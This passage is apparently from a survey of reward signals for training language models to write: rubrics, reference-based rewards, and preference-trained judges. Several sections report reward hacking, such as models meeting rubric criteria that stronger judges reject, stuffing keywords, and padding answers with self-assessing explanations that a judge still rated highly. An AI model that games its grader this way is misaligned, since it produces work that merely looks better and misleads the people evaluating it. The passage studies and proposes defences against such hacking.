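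The health criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics and from another paper on health rubrics, so training aimed at much the same criteria that the benchmark then used for grading. That is reasonable if the criteria are good, but it makes the gains weaker evidence of better medical answers in general.

### Meeting the criteria without improving

A judge can mark a criterion as met when it isn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and had three stronger models from different companies check the same responses. During training, the share of these new marks that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

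Typical mistakes were accepting one item when the criterion asked for two, crediting a claim that the response only implied, and accepting a related concept in place of the right one. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made these mistakes about one seventh as often. With it, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge, models that graded responses against the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded answers for including something, so a longer answer with more claims could meet more of them but also had more chances to be wrong.

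Mahmoud and colleagues found an early warning that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training succeeds, because the model behaves without the rubric as it would with it. The measure followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time. But it can only detect a failure to follow the rubric, so it can't detect inaccurate responses if the rubric leaves out accuracy.

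Other researchers also try to stop models from settling on one exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each group of responses on a random part of the rubric, so that a template that satisfies one criterion raises the score less reliably. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates exploitation before training and rewrites the rubric to catch it. All three make a rubric harder to exploit, but a person or model still has to choose the new criteria.

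### Checking a response against a reference

A reference text can supply the content that agreement lacks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts reference answers into checks that an ordinary program can run. Its method, RLVRR, uses GPT-4o-mini to list the key points of a reference answer, pick out short keywords for each, and write small programs that test style, such as length and formatting. The training reward is the average of a content score and a style score, with no judge involved.

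For each key point, let $K_z$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y$ the sequence of the same keywords in the response. The content score is

$$\frac{\text{len}(\text{LCS}(K_z, K_y))}{\max(\text{len}(K_z), \text{len}(K_y))}$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that occurs in both in the same order. Suppose a reference explains why summers are warmer, with the keywords "axis", "tilted", "direct sunlight" and "longer days". A response that swaps the last two scores 3/4. A response that repeats the whole list three times scores only 4/12, because the denominator grows with every repetition.

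When the researchers left out this detail and counted only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to include as many as possible, and its average score on five instruction-following benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

References can also correct a majority answer that is false. RLVRR would give little credit to the popular explanation that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer, because it lacks the keywords. But keyword matching doesn't test meaning, so "The axis is not tilted" could earn some credit for containing two of the four keywords in the right order.

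Qwen2.5-3B-Base averaged 31.1 across five benchmarks after training with RLVRR on 10,000 examples. Training it to imitate the reference answers gave 26.7 with the same number of examples and 30.5 with ten times as many. Training with a reward model gave 28.8, and training with GPT-4o-mini and a rubric gave 28.3. None of the benchmarks is mainly about fiction, and the method looks much less suitable for it. A reference story about a lighthouse would yield keywords such as "keeper" and "lamp", and the model would earn its reward by retelling that story.

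### Making a good text more probable

OPERA, the method of Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, uses reference texts without extracting anything from them. The model first writes out its reasoning, $z_i$, and then a response, $y_i$. The researchers measure how probable the reference text $y_{\text{ref}}$ would be as a continuation:

$$L_i = \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, z_i, y_i)$$

One part of the reward is the share of the other attempts with a lower $L$, so an attempt that beats 12 of 15 others gets 0.8. The other part counts how often the reference became more probable after the model reconsidered in its reasoning, as marked by words such as "wait" or "but". Each further success adds less, so the model gains little by reconsidering endlessly.

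*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of judging a plan by how well it predicts a good text. Its dataset, which OPERA also uses, includes stories from an online forum, with readers' upvotes as a rough sign of quality, and older books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works. It also includes examples from existing collections of instructions and answers.

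Suppose the reference for "Write a story" is the one about the sister who sells the piano. A plan for a quiet family quarrel makes that text more probable than a plan for another lighthouse story does, so OPERA steers the model away from its usual story. But a plan for the river story might be just as good and still score badly, because it leads to a different story. The reward measures closeness to one successful text, and it takes many references to average out this effect.

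Most of OPERA's improvement on Creative Writing V3, a benchmark judged by a language model, came before reinforcement learning. Supervised training on reasoning examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.25 to 71.92, and reinforcement learning with the reference reward then raised it only to 72.89. The reference reward helped more on the text-generation part of HelloBench, a benchmark of long texts, where the score rose from 41.96 to 49.79. When a rubric replaced the reference reward, the model scored 71.47 on Creative Writing V3 and 45.06 on the HelloBench part.

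### Training a judge on people's choices

The third source of information is a record of which texts people preferred. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 pairs of Chinese texts, filtered from 30,000 writing-related preferences at Alibaba. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to state what matters for a given pair, write a critique and score both texts from 0 to 10. The model earned a reward when it gave the higher score to the text people had preferred.

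To train a writing model with this judge, the method picks one response at random from each group as a reference and compares the rest with it. Responses that beat the reference get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This needs far fewer comparisons than RcRL, which compares every pair, but a very good or very bad reference would give nearly all the responses the same advantage. The method therefore drops a prompt if the sum of the advantages, whether positive or negative, is larger than 60% of the group size. In a group of 16, a prompt with a 10 to 6 split is kept and one with a 13 to 3 split is dropped.

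The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of pairs in one set of writing tasks and 54.8% in another, where guessing would give 50%. A conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score, was more accurate, at 64.7% and 62.8%, but the model trained with it wrote worse. On the company's own test, Qwen3-32B-Base rose from 1.23 to 3.84 after training with the pairwise judge and to 2.83 with the conventional reward model. The model trained on single scores had learned to add long explanations of how well its text met the request, averaging 417 units of length per response, compared with 58 for the other model.

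Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a judge will remain once a model starts to optimise against it. However, the two judges also came with different training algorithms, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the judge.

For longer fiction, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters had given only their verdicts, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasons. The researchers kept about 1,400 examples in which Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first, and trained a judge model to imitate them. They then trained the judge further by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on new pairs for which several large models all agreed.

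The finished judge matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model. When the judge supplied the rewards for training a 72-billion-parameter story model, people preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 72.4% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge reflects its particular annotators' preferences. The unanimous pairs also reflect the commercial models' preferences, and they leave out the stories on which good judges might differ.

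### What each signal costs and whose taste it carries

| Signal | Main cost | Resistance to reward hacking | Source of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| RcRL | At least 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are active | Rankings can't saturate and the criteria change, but the judge is frozen | The rubric's author and the original model |
| RLVRR | About $21 to prepare the data, and 0.7% more time per step than random rewards | Penalises keyword stuffing but can miss false statements | The model that wrote the references |
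| OPERA | Reference texts and 20,000 reasoning examples | No judge to fool, but imitating the reference may pay | Forum readers, authors and the compilers of the data |
| Writing-Zero | Thousands of human preferences and a large judge | Much less padding than with single scores | The people who rated one company's texts |
| Storytelling judge | Over 4,000 expert comparisons, plus labels from commercial models | Better stories than with a conventional reward model, but no direct test of hacking | Screenwriters and the commercial models |

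RLVRR takes by far the least compute to run, and it suits tasks where good answers share most of their content, such as explanations. Good stories vary more, and a rubric or a trained judge leaves more room for that variation. A rubric is also easier to inspect and change than a trained judge. A developer who dislikes the rule about unresolved mystery can delete it, but would have trouble finding a preference for mystery inside a trained judge.

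No study compares all of these signals, so it is less clear which one best resists reward hacking. RLVRR and OPERA both beat a rubric in their own experiments, but neither was compared with RcRL, whose growing rubric and pairwise verdicts did much better on fiction than a fixed rubric with absolute scores.

### One language model grading another

Most of these results were judged by a language model, so a model may score well because it has learned what language models rate highly. When Jia and colleagues trained the base model on single scores, some of its responses became largely unreadable, but the WritingBench judge still gave it 8.87 out of 10, the highest score in the comparison. Part of the evidence for OPERA and for the corrected confidence reward for creative writing also comes from WritingBench.

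The judge used for evaluation may also apply the same criteria as the training. FictionBench tells GPT-5.2 to consider originality, coherence, plot and adherence to the prompt, all of which are in RcRL's rubric. Using several judges helps somewhat. On Creative Writing V3, judges from three companies preferred RcRL's stories to the original model's in 59.2% to 69.3% of comparisons. But one of them, Claude 4.5 Opus, gave RcRL slightly lower marks than the original model (40.0 against 40.8) when it scored the stories one at a time, so the result depends partly on whether the judge compares stories or scores them individually.

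A deeper worry is that training on feedback, which makes a model's writing more predictable, might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two older families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote short stories and compared pairs of stories written by the other family's models.

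The stories became more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured with the other family's untrained model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. No judge's preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point, although with only ten prompts the true increase could be as large as five points for the most different pairs. This makes it less likely, at least for small models, that the training is circular in the sense of teaching judges to prefer predictable writing. It doesn't rule out that the judges already preferred familiar writing before this training, as earlier studies had reported.

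Training made the judges more sensitive to length and order. When asked which text was more creative, the trained judges could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All of them passed the same check when asked which text was better. RcRL's last criterion is originality, and its judge is also a small model, so a developer would benefit from running this check on each criterion before using it as a reward.

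Using human readers avoids the circularity of models judging models, but these studies seldom used them to compare reward signals. In the most direct comparison, Li and colleagues trained two story models in the same way, one with their judge and one with a conventional reward model, and people preferred the first 62.7% of the time. Jia and colleagues compared two models that had both started from supervised training. On 166 requests, people preferred the one trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the one trained on single scores 18 times, and called the other 120 a tie. On WritingBench, the single-score model did better, 8.77 to 8.68. A lead of 28 to 18 could easily be chance, so it would take a much larger human test to tell which signal trains the better writer.
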